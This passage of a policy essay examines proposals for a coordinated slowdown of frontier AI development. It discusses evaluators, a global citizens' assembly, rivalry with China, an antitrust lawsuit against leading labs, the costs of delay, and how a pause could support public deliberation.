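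Landemore and Tang's claim is more plausible for the companies than for the governments. Company leaders at least say they fear the same disaster, and some have made sacrifices. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor. But a company willing to delay for six weeks might not be willing to delay for a year.

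In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that monitoring will restrain anyone. He objects to Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors work inside the banks, arguing that those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a credible report that a rival has kept its word could be enough. Since nobody knows which game the companies are playing, a law that provides for both evaluators and penalties is safer than evaluators alone.

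### A citizens' assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang think the evaluators can provide verification but cannot serve as the credible witness, because evaluators who depend on one company will not reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly for that role. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

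Random selection helps because Washington and Beijing would each distrust a witness chosen by the other, but neither could easily rig a lottery that both had watched. Members also have no shares in an AI company to protect. However, an assembly cannot directly check whether a company is training a forbidden model. It would rely on evaluators, and companies may keep the evidence confidential, as Anthropic did after METR's study. Chinese members would also need to be free to criticise their government, and Americans would need to believe that they were. The assembly would therefore be better at judging what counts as compliance than whether a company has complied.

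A global assembly could meet fairly quickly. In late 2021, 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed the climate crisis online for 68 hours over about three months. But that assembly took much longer to prepare than to hold, and it had no power over the governments at the climate summit it addressed. An assembly on AI that governments and developers were expected to obey would take even longer to negotiate. If the timing in Amodei's worst fear is right, such an assembly would probably come too late to arrange the first slowdown.

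This makes the proposal somewhat circular, since the slowdown is supposed to depend on the assembly, which needs time that only a slowdown can provide. The companies could avoid this by starting with a short slowdown on terms they already accept, checked by evaluators. Before the slowdown ends, they could ask the assembly to confirm or replace those terms. The assembly would then be deciding whether to continue a slowdown, which is easier than starting one.

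### Rivalry with China

The main American argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. Landemore and Tang observe that the international race is also companies' best excuse for racing each other at home.

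*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. They learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and could also steal American algorithms and models. The paper calls its proposals tentative, and its argument applies only to the part of China's progress that depends on copying. If Chinese developers kept advancing anyway, a slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would eliminate it.

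Condon reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits the pace of development, but telling each other about accidents is a mild form of the assurance a stag hunt requires. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China. Those restrictions might preserve an American lead long enough to make slowing down safe, but they also give China reason to suspect that coordination is meant to keep it behind.

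### The antitrust dispute

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together. On 18 September, six days after the statements by Amodei and the others, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide and cite the July statement as evidence that coordination began earlier.

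The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer warns that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs therefore share some of Amodei's fears but disagree with him about who should have the authority to set the pace.

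The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, because four executives can publicly endorse the same idea on the same day without promising one another anything. If they did agree, good intentions might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

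Competitors can solve a stag hunt by telling one another their plans and checking that nobody exceeds an agreed limit, but this makes the antitrust problem worse because cartels do the same to keep prices high. It would be safer for evaluators to report to a public body that sets the limit. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The government set a precedent in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment with a defence against antitrust suits. A similar arrangement for AI could require published minutes and a seat for consumers, which would answer part of the plaintiffs' complaint.

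### What a slowdown would cost, and who would gain

Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he also gives a reason to regret a slowdown. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some patients would die because of a year's delay. Fewer would die if hospitals and laboratories kept using existing models, and if clinical trials rather than AI limited how quickly new treatments arrived. Some patients could still die because of the delay, so a decision to slow down needs public deliberation as much as a decision to release a dangerous model does.

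A slowdown can also be wasted or do harm. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose warned that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so developers could jump ahead when it ended, leaving society less time to adjust than if progress had been steady. This objection applies more to a complete halt than to slower development, and a gradual return to normal training would partly address it.

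The companies that ask for a slowdown may also profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed a slowdown. A limit that applies equally to every company tends to keep the leader ahead. This is a reason not to let the leading company write the terms, though it does not show that Amodei is insincere, and a slowdown could be good for both Anthropic and the public.

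### Whether anyone would use the time to deliberate

Amodei mentions public deliberation as one benefit of a slower pace, but he would use the time mainly for research on making models safe. OpenAI used its first pause for security work. The OECD's average durations for citizens' assemblies and juries suggest that a slowdown designed for technical work may be too short for public deliberation.

| Delay | Length | Deliberation that would fit |
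|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | 2 weeks | A jury meeting on consecutive days, if already recruited |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | The same |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 weeks | An average jury, if already recruited |
| Waiting period that Amodei proposes for the law | 60 to 90 days | An average jury, with a few weeks for a response |
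| Pause requested in 2023 | At least 6 months | A jury, including recruitment and a response |
| Time that Amodei hopes to gain | A year or two | A citizens' assembly, with a response if the time is nearer two years |

Even enough time would not guarantee public deliberation or legislation. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that hardly anyone has described a more democratic alternative to private decisions by executives and officials. Parekh, summarising reporting by The New York Times, notes that dozens of AI safety bills were stuck in Congress in September and that a House committee chairman expected no vote until the following year. If a slowdown relieves the pressure to act, legislators might wait even longer.

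The American public appears to want AI development to slow down. In five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. Austin cites a poll in which 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. These results don't show what people would do with the extra time.

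### What a pause would need

A pause will improve public judgment only if people know what they are supposed to decide. A useful agenda would pose narrower questions than "Is AI too dangerous?", such as what a developer must demonstrate before it trains a model that can do most AI research by itself, and who may inspect the evidence. Organisers should recruit participants and agree on the briefing materials before the pause begins, because otherwise half of it may pass before anyone meets. During the pause, researchers can test existing models to help answer participants' questions.

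The participants also need a mandate from someone who can act on their conclusions. In the United States, it would have to come from Congress or an agency with legal powers over training, because a company that paused voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. Without a mandate, developers have little reason to take part and participants have little reason to compromise.

The condition for ending a pause matters most for avoiding paralysis. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has met its condition, which is that it be confident in its safeguards. A condition that society be ready for more powerful AI would be worse, since opponents could always deny that it had been met, as happened in the European dispute over GM crops. A better rule would set an end date, specify the tests that developers must pass to resume earlier, and state what happens if the participants cannot agree. Without agreement,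 training might resume in stages, under the strictest safeguards that any leading developer had already accepted. Neither side would then gain much by refusing to agree.

Organisers could also use a deliberative poll's surveys and a comparison group to check whether the extra time had improved anyone's judgment. Deliberation probably made the difference if only the participants changed their minds and they could explain the case against their own view. If both groups changed equally, the news was probably responsible. Some participants might conclude that the pause had been a mistake, and organisers should count that as a success too.
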